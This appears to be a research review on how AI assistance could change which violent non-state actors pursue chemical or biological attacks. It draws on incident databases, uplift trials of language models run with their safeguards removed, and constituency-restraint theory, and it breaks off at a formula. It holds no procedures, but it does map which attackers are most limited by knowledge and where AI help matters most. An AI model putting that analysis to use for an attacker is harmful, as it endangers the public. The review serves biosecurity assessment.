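# How AI assistance changes which violent actors could pursue biological or chemical attacks

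## The types of actor, and why so few have tried

Chemical and biological terrorism is the use of poisons or disease-causing agents as weapons by people who do not act for a state. It makes up a very small part of terrorism. Only 433 of the 181,691 terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2017 (0.24 percent) involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, according to *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents pursue such weapons. Artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to the subject because it might make the science easier. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that by 2025 several AI developers were testing their models for dangerous biological skills, and some warned that the models might soon help novices create known biological threats.

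A biological or chemical attack needs somebody who wants to carry it out and is able to. Ability requires money, colleagues, a place to work and enough time before the police arrive, as well as knowledge. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, write that an actor has to become aware of a technology, decide to pursue it, and then succeed in acquiring it. They conclude that analysts should look for particular pairings of group and technology rather than worry about either by itself.

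AI assistance mainly affects an actor's ability. This effect is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in an actor's chance of success, or the saving in time and skill, that AI gives over other available sources such as the internet. How much uplift matters depends on what was holding the actor back. Bruce Ivins, the US Army anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of posting the anthrax letters of 2001, already had the training and access, so a chatbot would have added little. AI would also add little for a well-funded insurgent movement that could hire chemists but abstains because its supporters would desert it if it used chemical weapons. AI could matter most for people who already want to kill in this way but lack the ability. Righetti chose to study people acting alone partly because they are among the least able attackers today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

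### Who the actors are

Most classifications sort violent actors by cause. A nationalist-separatist group fights for the independence or power of an ethnic or national community. A jihadist organisation fights for an Islamist political order and justifies its violence in religious terms. An apocalyptic group believes the present world is about to end and sees mass death as necessary or welcome. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Single-issue movements, such as those for animal rights or against abortion, have a violent fringe. The extreme right includes neo-Nazis, white supremacists and some anti-government militants.

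The term "lone actor" describes how people organise rather than what they believe, so a lone actor can also belong to one of the other categories. Righetti defines the term as one person, or a cell of up to five, whom no organisation or state directs. His examples include Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Omar Mateen, who turned to violence because of jihadist ideas but had no formal link to the Islamic State and took no instructions from it. The other categories can also overlap with each other. Hamas claims to fight for a nation and justifies its violence by religion, so it could fit two of them.

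These labels matter here because different types of actor have different constituencies to please. A constituency is the people whose support, money, recruits or shelter a violent group depends on, or in whose name it claims to act. A separatist movement usually has a large constituency and lives among it, while a lone actor may have none, or only an imagined one. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post based a typology of restraint on this difference. *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* (Cronin, 2003), a report for the US Congress, gives fear of alienating constituencies as one of two historical reasons why most groups have avoided such weapons.

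### Why the class of weapon matters

Chemical and biological weapons are very different for an attacker who cares who dies. The harm from a chemical weapon stays fairly close to the place and time of release, so the attacker can choose the victims by choosing the target, roughly as a bomber does, and can claim afterwards to have struck an enemy.

A non-contagious biological agent makes people ill after a delay but does not spread from person to person. Examples include anthrax and toxins such as ricin, which are poisons produced by living things. The attacker has less control over timing and bystanders than with a bomb, but the agent still harms only the people it reaches directly. The anthrax letters of 2001, sent to media offices and two senators, killed five people and left 17 others seriously ill. Ackerman and Jacome note that toxins have limited potential for mass casualties because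 they are neither infectious nor contagious.

A contagious agent spreads from person to person, so the attacker can choose only the first victims. The disease may reach the attacker's own town, fellow believers or family. For a group with a constituency, this risk nearly rules out such a weapon, and Righetti lists it among the main arguments for thinking that few terrorists would want one. The risk does not deter someone who considers all of humanity guilty, and a person acting alone has fewer people to protect. In 2018, Ackerman and Jacome found no evidence that any non-state actor had ever carried out a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent.

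### What the historical counts contain

The most useful public count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) introduced an early version of START's database, which leaves out crimes with no ideological motive. Righetti, using a 2024 edition, gives 581 recorded attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45 percent) succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26 percent). Attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded in 26 of 130 cases (20 percent), and those by individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 (21 percent).

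A slightly newer edition, START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, lists its last update as 31 December 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that it contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Chemical agents were involved in 76.9 percent of all events and biological agents in 22.3 percent, and about half of the biological events involved a toxin. Among the attacks and attempts, 83.5 percent used a chemical agent and only 28 cases used a biological one. The database records no attacks or attempts since 2011 that used a biological agent other than a toxin.

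Binder's figures also help to interpret Righetti's. A share of 22.3 percent works out at about 132 biological events, 28 of which reached an attack or an attempt. This is so close to Righetti's 26 in 130 that both are probably counting the same thing. If so, Righetti's "success" means that someone at least attempted an attack, which is a much weaker achievement than having a working weapon. The casualty figures support this distinction. Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone through the agent itself, and known deaths over 35 years total 546. Binder warns that the true total is probably higher, since the number of deaths is unknown for 28 attacks.

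Binder's breakdown by ideology uses START's own labels, which match the actor types above only approximately ("cult", for instance, is wider than "apocalyptic group").

| Ideology | Attacks or attempted attacks | All events | Share reaching an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 70 | 199 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 56 | 126 | 44% |
| Left wing | 28 | 41 | 68% |
| Cult | 27 | 44 | 61% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
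| Animal rights | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| Right wing | 2 | 22 | 9% |
| Environmental | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Criminal, Sikh, other or unknown | 69 | 126 | 55% |

The last column is a poor measure of competence. Opponents of abortion were surely not the most capable chemical terrorists of the period, and their score of 22 out of 22 more likely means that nobody heard about the plots that came to nothing. The extreme right's 2 out of 22 may be partly because police caught plotters early. The totals also don't measure how inclined each type is to pursue these weapons, because nobody has counted the Islamist, nationalist or extreme-right actors who never considered them.

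A few campaigns also dominate the numbers. Binder traces the three main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A spike in 1998 consists almost entirely of 22 events that the Chinese government reported and attributed to a single group. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place in or around an active insurgency. The mix of actors therefore depends on which organisations are fighting at the time. In an earlier edition with 517 cases, Ackerman and Jacome attributed 31 percent of incidents between 1990 and 2016 to religious extremists, but 71 percent of those between 2012 and 2016.

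People acting alone account for 14.2 percent of Binder's events, and small autonomous cells for another 7.8 percent (START allows a cell up to nine members, so some of these would fall outside Righetti's definition). START also keeps a separate database of named perpetrators, which includes criminals. Of 184 individuals, 136 had criminal motives, such as a private grudge. Twelve individuals killed five or more people each, 203 in total, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. All twelve were criminal cases, so a count restricted to ideology, such as Binder's, leaves out the deadliest individuals on record.

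The record has serious gaps, and some well-known cases have also been exaggerated. A database that draws only on open sources misses plotters who gave up quietly or whom the police stopped without publicity. Righetti notes that successes are easier to observe than attempts, so the success rates above are probably too high. For example, public sources show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, while some of the specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intended such an attack. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and thinks it possible, though unproven, that many people who carried out ordinary bombings had first looked into more exotic weapons. The record also overrepresents the United States, which supplies 21.1 percent of events and 34.6 percent of named perpetrators. Binder attributes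 this mostly to the country's open courts and press. On exaggeration, Cronin cites *Toxic Terror*, the case studies that the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker collected in 2000, for the finding that several of the most quoted examples were overblown or lacked evidence.

Knowing how many attempts have gone unseen would help explain why attacks are rare. If many people have secretly tried and failed, the wish for such a weapon is fairly common and difficulty has protected everyone else. If few have tried, then few people wanted one to begin with.

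### Few want it, or few can do it

In the 1970s Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the classic argument from motive, that terrorists want a large audience rather than a large death toll. On this view, a massacre by poison or disease would defeat the purpose of most political violence, which is to win attention and concessions. Tucker's collection lent the argument some support, because each famous case that proves unfounded leaves fewer people who seriously tried.

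By the turn of the century, many analysts thought this restraint was weakening. Cronin reports that religious groups made up 2 of 64 identified terrorist groups in 1980 and 25 of 58 in 1995, although changes in classification may explain some of the rise. She wrote that such groups might feel unconstrained by "the scruples of earthly constituencies", and that groups operating far from home had less reason to fear killing their own people. She nevertheless put technical difficulty first among the reasons a group like al-Qaeda might hold back. Her other reasons concerned a group's preferences: bombs kill more people with less effort, groups copy what has worked before, and a volunteer willing to die in an explosion may balk at a slow death from disease.

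Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, has argued most forcefully that the difficulty of making these weapons keeps the threat low. In books published in 2004 and 2005, he argued that American officials were exaggerating the threat. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) repeats the argument with more than a decade of further evidence. He called the current threat potential "very low" for all four classes of weapon and described the government's attack scenarios as ranging from highly exaggerated to hysterical. He objected that officials had modelled how an excellent weapon would spread over a city without asking who could have made one. After 2001, several senior figures predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, but none occurred. Leitenberg attributes the failures of Aum Shinrikyo's and al-Qaeda's biological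 efforts to technical problems, including a lack of competent people.

The trend since then fits his scepticism but does not prove his explanation. Binder finds that events have generally declined since about 2000, except in 2005 and the Islamic State years, and that 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Continued difficulty would produce that pattern, but so would better policing or the defeat of the most interested organisations. Attackers' preference for chemicals over disease is just as ambiguous, since chemical weapons are both easier to make and easier to aim.

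Individual cases distinguish the two explanations better than totals do. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda wanted these weapons, worked at them and achieved far less than they hoped, so for them difficulty was a real barrier. By contrast, Ackerman and Jacome judged that Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, had no current motive to use such weapons against the West, although its money, networks and Iranian backing put it in a much better position to do so than any Sunni jihadist group. Leitenberg, who emphasised technical difficulty, also expected Hezbollah and Hamas not to pursue these weapons, though both groups were strong, well organised and in control of territory. The abandoned plots fall between these cases. In at least 12 of the 32, the plotters still wanted to kill but moved on to a conventional attack, which was easier. Each explanation seems right about different actors, so any single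 answer for "terrorists" is misleading.

The two explanations imply different effects of AI. If difficulty has been the main barrier, easier access to expertise should lead to more attempts, and more of those should result in attacks, first among the kinds of actor who have already tried and failed. If attempts are rare because few people want such a weapon, their number should stay about the same, and AI would change only how likely the few who try are to succeed.

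The risk can be serious even if few people want to carry out such an attack, because the expected number of successful attacks also depends on the chance that each serious attempt succeeds. In a hypothetical decade with ten attempts, a 2 percent chance of success gives 0.2 expected successes, and a 10 percent chance gives one. With a contagious agent, one success might be enough for a catastrophe. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that the wish to start an epidemic is exceptionally rare, but several still thought an attempt plausible about once in a generation.

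The wish to carry out such an attack also depends partly on how difficult it would be. Righetti observes that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. Ackerman and Jacome add that one successful attack, even a lucky one, could encourage others by showing that it can be done. Both effects would be strongest among people who already accept mass killing but have rejected these weapons as impractical. A separatist movement that depends on its neighbours' goodwill would still have the same reason not to use them, however easy the science became.

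## What AI assistance changes for an attacker

The main obstacles to a biological or chemical attack are knowledge, planning, manual skill, materials and secrecy. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly produces text, so it can help directly with knowledge and planning but only indirectly with manual skill and secrecy. It cannot supply materials.

An attacker has to overcome all of these obstacles, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 10 percent chance of mastering the practical work and, separately, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials and escaping notice. The chance of managing both is 1 percent. If a model doubles the chance of mastering the work, the overall chance doubles to 2 percent, and the project will still almost certainly fail. An organisation with good scientists might already have a 90 percent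 chance of mastering the practical work, so even a model that made success at that work certain would raise its overall chance by only about a ninth.

### Four kinds of help

The simplest kind of help is finding and explaining information. Search engines already do part of this, so most researchers compare AI users with people who have only the internet. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing one question and getting a synthesis is still very different from hunting for the pieces oneself and probably failing. This kind of help saves time and improves understanding, but it doesn't provide materials or manual skill, or make a beginner better at telling a right answer from a confident wrong one.

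A model can also help someone turn scattered knowledge into a plan by setting out which tasks depend on others, how long each may take and what is missing. This may prevent false starts, and someone who can see how to finish may be slower to give up. Someone still has to carry out the plan with real materials and without attracting attention.

Coaching through practical problems addresses a different obstacle, which is that experiments often fail and beginners often cannot tell why. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes diagnosing a failed experiment and correcting the next one as skills nobody learns from a textbook alone. A model can answer questions about a failure at any hour, but only from what the user describes or photographs, and a beginner may not notice the detail that matters.

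Finally, a model might replace people whom a project would otherwise have to recruit. This matters most for secrecy, since each recruit may refuse, talk or turn out to be an informer. But using a model could also expose the project, because some developers monitor what people ask. A specialist's advice is easier to replace than their physical work in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes systems that combine language models with laboratory robots and do some routine work with little human handling. An attacker would need access to such equipment, which is again a materials problem. Developers have started to track this capability. OpenAI's latest safety documentation includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself, according to *Biosecurity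 Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

### Experiments with written plans and questions

Researchers first measured uplift by scoring written attack plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attacker, for the American think tank RAND. Fifteen groups of three people took part. According to a summary by the training company AI CERTs, there were four fictional scenarios, and each group had up to 80 hours to draft a plan. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Judges scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale.

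The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The news site DailyAI reported that no group produced a workable plan, with or without a model. RAND concluded in its abstract that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But with so few groups, one unusually able member could move the average, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

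OpenAI ran a larger experiment at about the same time, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course completed five written research tasks. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Specialists graded the answers without knowing which came from AI users. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and by 0.25 among the others. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the AI users were no faster.

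The difference between those two figures is unreliable evidence that trained people benefit more. OpenAI gave only the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may reflect the version rather than their training. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the RAND and OpenAI experiments were too limited to be conclusive and were most useful as guides to designing better ones.

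Better trials were slow to appear. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed only one trial, by Anthropic, though it evidently left out OpenAI's earlier study. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan, some with the internet alone and some with a version of Claude without its safeguards. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the results.

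By 2026 there was clear evidence that language models help novices solve biology problems that can be done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without the models on eight sets of such problems. Access raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 figure seems to be a ratio of odds, since 17 percent is only about three and a half times 5 percent, but the effect is large by either measure.

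The one exception was a test that required long written answers. Novices without a model averaged 0.582 and those with one averaged 0.534, which is no real difference. Writing long answers is probably closer to running a project than answering short questions is, so this result deserves more weight than one test in eight would normally get.

Beginners also seem to get less out of a model than it can do on its own. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Leading experts who attempted parts of it averaged 22 percent, Hindustan Times reports, and novices with AI help scored 28 percent. Recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. The novices may have used older models, which would account for part of the gap. Another likely reason is that people who know little ask poor questions and do not recognise good answers.

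### The laboratory trial

Answering questions about an experiment is very different from performing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of its kind so far, which tested practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were switched off, so the trial measured the models' capabilities rather than how often they refused.

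The participants worked on their own for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together represent part of a virologist's practical work. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in general use of language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent).

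This is a null result, but a weak one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, which left little to compare. The researchers later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect on whether novices finish, but it could have missed a doubling.

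Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had registered in advance. It also offers little sign that small gains compound over a project. If a gain of 1.42 compounded over three tasks, success would be nearly 2.9 times as likely, but the model's estimate for completing the three core tasks was 1.32, again with an interval that includes no effect.

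Other measurements suggest that AI did help people make progress. The researchers divided the work into 22 stages, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI users than of the others had got that far. On one task, 68.8 percent of the AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did no better on that task than people who used them less. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident that the models were helping, while those without AI became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

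The trial's success rates are a poor forecast of how a real attacker would do. Participants had an easier situation than an attacker because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, nobody had to hide, and they practised separate tasks without joining them into one project. But they could work only 20 hours a week for eight weeks, and the rules forbade them to study at home, so an obsessive person with two years might learn a good deal more.

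### How far tacit knowledge protects

Many people think the trial confirms that tacit knowledge is the real barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn through practice and from mentors, and that written instructions convey poorly. If a lack of it explains why the novices failed, they would have failed even with better text, and better chatbots should do little to help untrained people.

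*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, complicates this reading. It draws on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and concentrates on a task that began with choices people could make entirely at a computer and ended with work by hand. In the original coding, 56 AI users appeared to have made the right choices, but only 12 of them (21 percent) then succeeded, which looked like a failure of manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so as many as 41 percent of those with a real chance succeeded.

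Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope better with badly phrased questions. They accept that nobody can know whether the misadvised participants would have failed later anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest of the group, in which case 41 percent is too optimistic for the others.

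*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) disputes the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. It points out that researchers use the term for at least three things: judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't, bodily skill such as a steady hand, and know-how that belongs to a team that has worked together. These take very different amounts of time to acquire. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and weeks without one, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. The paper argues that security specialists who treat all of this as one barrier are relying too much on the part that is easy to overcome.

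Jia and colleagues support this by pointing to the large number of students, and even schoolchildren, who learn basic laboratory work. But most of those learners have teachers and courses designed for them. The participants in the trial had neither, and about 94 percent of them did not complete the core sequence. Still, the trial gives Jia and colleagues some support. The novices did much better than expected on the task that specialists had thought especially dependent on tacit skill, and much worse than expected on others, so the specialists' intuitions about which parts are hard were unreliable in both directions. Lack of training probably does stop most beginners most of the time, but nobody has measured how long it holds back a persistent one.

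### Trained people and newer models

No laboratory trial comparable to Hong's has tested people who already have scientific training. The closest evidence is in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan. Graders counted how many of 18 critical errors each plan contained. Any one of these errors would make the whole procedure fail.

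The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, significantly better than a comparison group of six who had only the internet. Ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete plan, and Anthropic had decided that it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable. The small groups may explain why users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than users of Opus 4.6, although the Opus 4.5 users also had an extra day.

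In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked without a biologist and averaged 4.0 errors, so on this written task a person with a doctorate and the model did no better than the model alone. Five runs are too few to settle whether AI can replace recruits, and writing a plan is the part of the work best suited to a language model. Still, the result suggests that a model might first replace specialists in giving advice.

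In a separate trial, ten biologists with the same model each produced a plan for a catastrophic scenario. The graders judged none of the plans to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model at length. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means the model saves an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two of the biology specialists rated it as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable colleague, and none gave the top score. Several said it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that it might only seem so because people cannot spot mistakes outside their own field, a problem the novices also had. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023 rather than today's internet, so readers should be careful when comparing its judgements with Hong's.

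Newer models still have trouble with experimental judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI systems the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best performers in September 2026, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The systems interpreted earlier experiments well and often chose correctly after a one-sentence hint, so they had more trouble deciding what mattered than they did with missing knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, usually could not supply such a hint. However, the grading rewards agreement with what one laboratory actually did, so a different but sensible choice might have scored badly.

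The 2025 trial is therefore not a good estimate for late 2026. Both the advice and the public's skill in asking for it have changed, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Safeguards have changed too. Most of the experiments above deliberately removed them, whereas the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes a general-use version that blocks high-risk work in biology. An ordinary user may therefore get much less help than the trials measured.

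### Which obstacle binds whom

Chan and colleagues expect the uplift from AI to vary by type of user, and they ask evaluators to report it separately for each. They think people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. People acting alone gain information and help with problems but remain short of expertise and practical ability. An organised group can pool its members' skills to use the same information. States and groups with similar resources gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement may matter in absolute terms when they already have specialists and good equipment. These expectations are based on reasoning from the literature, and no experiment has directly compared these types of user.

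The obstacles an attacker faces also determine which defences can work. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred, according to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). A funded non-state organisation falls somewhere between the two.

The table applies this to attackers at four levels of resources. A small cell means two to five people. A trained individual works outside an institution, so the category excludes insiders such as Bruce Ivins. The entries on what limits each type of attacker are all judgements. The last column separates what researchers have measured about AI from what they have not.

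| Profile | Obstacle that binds | Whether AI loosens it | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice individual | Practical skill, and recognising mistakes; after that, materials | Slightly in 2025, possibly more now; materials remain an obstacle | Measured for separate tasks with mid-2025 models by Hong and colleagues, with an interval that includes no effect. Judgement for newer models and for a whole project |
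| Trained individual | Gaps outside their own speciality, time, and materials obtained without notice | Probably yes for gaps and time; little for materials or secrecy | Measured only for written plans, in Anthropic's small trials. Judgement for laboratory work |
| Small cell | Lacking a specialist, when recruiting one risks exposure | Partly: a model may replace some advice, but not practised hands | Mouton and colleagues measured no gain in planning with the models of 2023. Judgement for current models and for recruitment |
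| Funded organisation | Keeping competent people and a safe place to work, if it wants such a weapon at all | Little in relative terms; it may save skilled staff time | Judgement only |

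## How dependence on supporters restrains a group

An organisation with money, trained members and safe territory is better placed than any other non-state attacker to produce a chemical or biological weapon. But it usually gets those advantages from supporters, who can withdraw them. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), a study by the American defence think tank CSBA, suggested that perhaps most of the largest and most capable terrorist groups may be disinclined to cause mass casualties with any weapon. If so, the supporters who make a group capable have also tended to restrain it, and AI would matter most where it makes people capable without such supporters.

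### From lost support to a forbidden weapon

A violent group has to keep replacing members who are arrested or killed. It also needs money, safe houses, and neighbours who do not report it. A group with political aims also wants sympathisers abroad to press its enemy for concessions. Few of these supporters are fighters, and many only tolerate the group. Forest (2012) writes in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism* that even the need for tolerance gives a group reason to hesitate before a catastrophic attack.

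Killing at random, or with a weapon that most people find abhorrent, puts this support at risk. The dead may include supporters. Sympathisers who could defend the shooting of a soldier may be unable to defend a mass poisoning, and Forest expects them to come to see the group as deranged murderers instead of fighters for a legitimate cause. Tucker, in his introduction to *Toxic Terror*, adds that the government would probably respond with repression severe enough to destroy the group. The group would face that repression with fewer supporters willing to hide it.

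Leaders who foresee these losses have a reason to forbid the weapon, even if they have no moral objection to it. They can usually enforce the ban because they control the group's money, specialists and premises. Al-Qaeda's leaders reportedly cancelled one chemical plot, though their reasons are still disputed.

Members lower down can also resist. Tucker points out that some may object on moral grounds, and that an objector who leaves may become an informer. A talk by Post, summarised in the Wilson Center's *When Hatred Is Bred in the Bone*, makes this safeguard look less dependable. He described a pressure to conform inside such groups so strong that disagreement can lead to expulsion or death. That fear might keep an objector quiet or send him to the police.

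Besides moral objections, a chemical or biological programme can face internal competition for resources. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, borrows a model from the study of how states adopt new weapons. In this model, the people promoting a weapon must overcome a series of thresholds, each of which takes money and effort that the organisation could have used elsewhere. A commander who wants more rifles may therefore oppose a chemical programme as firmly as a member who objects on moral grounds.

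Forest argues from history that something besides practical difficulty must be restraining violent groups. Private firms dealing in relevant materials and technologies have multiplied over several decades, yet attacks have not risen meaningfully. The argument is weaker than it looks, because materials are only one of the practical obstacles.

### Post's typology

In a chapter of *Toxic Terror* (2000) and a 2002 article, Jerrold Post asked how far this reasoning applies to each type of group. He also testified to Congress on 12 October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks and while the first anthrax cases were coming to light (House Committee on Government Reform, *Combating Terrorism*, 2002). Other specialists had described what terrorists could do, and Post said he would address only what they would and would not do.

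For each type of group, he considered a hoax, a small attack, a large attack and a catastrophic one. He thought the main psychological threshold was willingness to cause mass casualties, and that the choice of weapon mattered less. Poison can be used to assassinate one person, and the September 11 hijackers had just killed thousands without chemical or biological weapons. A group might therefore be willing to use a chemical weapon on a few enemies but still refuse to kill a crowd.

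Post thought mass casualties would damage both social-revolutionary groups, such as Italy's Red Brigades, and nationalist-separatist groups, such as the Provisional IRA, because both want attention for their cause and influence over Western opinion. Any attack that hurt their own constituents would also damage them. He thought a small attack that spared those constituents was possible but unlikely. A Palestinian group, for example, might attack Tel Aviv but not Jerusalem, which has a large Palestinian population.

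Post testified that extreme right-wing groups were held back instead by a lack of resources and technology, although individuals on the movement's fringe had been responsible for a number of the small chemical and biological attacks on record. He said little about whom these groups might be afraid of offending.

He was most worried about religious groups, including both Islamist extremists and new religions such as Aum Shinrikyo. He thought they were under little psychological constraint and that some actively wanted extreme casualties. Some terrorists he interviewed told him there was no moral limit to the destruction they would accept. But he thought they lacked the resources for a catastrophic attack unless a state helped them, and expected local attacks at most. They were also doing well enough with conventional weapons to have little reason to change.

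Post summarised all this in a chart. When the committee's chairman asked about it, Post agreed that the ticks were somewhat misleading. A tick meant that a group had fewer motives for holding back, not that it was likely to attack.

Post said that more than 40 percent of recent terrorist attacks had gone unclaimed, and he attributed this to religious extremists who wanted to expel the West and did not care about influencing it. They did not need a headline in the *New York Times*, he said, because God would know. But a group may also stay silent because it fears how its own supporters would react. In that case, an unclaimed attack would be a sign that the group depends on them.

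### Replies to the typology

Staub's *Notes on Terrorism*, the reply printed in the same journal issue as Post's 2002 article, mostly accepted Post's account. It distinguished between two audiences, a group's own society, whose members' lives the group has to respect, and foreign countries that might support it. But Staub thought that how to prevent terrorism in general was a more important question than Post's, since groups that would never use poison can still cause tremendous destruction.

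John Parachini, a RAND analyst who testified beside Post at the U.S. House of Representatives, disagreed more directly. He thought religion was only the surface of these groups' motives, because Osama bin Laden and Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, both talked about politics too. He also argued that people who see themselves as warriors in a cosmic struggle need at least some of their number to survive and continue it. That need is a restraint, even though Parachini did not think they recognised any limit on destruction itself, and it would be strongest for a contagious agent.

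Other critics have disputed the division between political and religious groups. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo*, a reply to an earlier version of Tucker's argument, pointed out that Aum wanted supreme power in Japan, which is a political goal, and asked which category Hamas belonged in. Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, found the same overlap in a survey of the main types. For instance, factions of the IRA had both Marxist and religious elements, and groups that look alike often have quite different doctrines.

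In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious community in Oregon, deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning that made 751 people ill. According to Zanders, they wanted to keep local voters at home during a county election, and their leader reportedly said that it was best not to hurt people but that nobody should worry if a few died. They abandoned the plan once they saw that it would not change the result. Post's scheme would class them as a new religion with little to restrain it, yet they behaved like a political group using limited means to reach a specific, limited goal, although they were careless about whom the attack might kill.

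Despite these objections, dependence on supporters still restrains a group, but the objections show that ideology is a poor guide to how strong the restraint is. A better guide is whose support the group needs to survive and what those people would refuse to forgive.

### What better odds are worth

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the same AI assistance could tempt one group and put off another. Suppose that a group's leaders judge an attempt by this formula:

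value of trying = p(G − aB) − c

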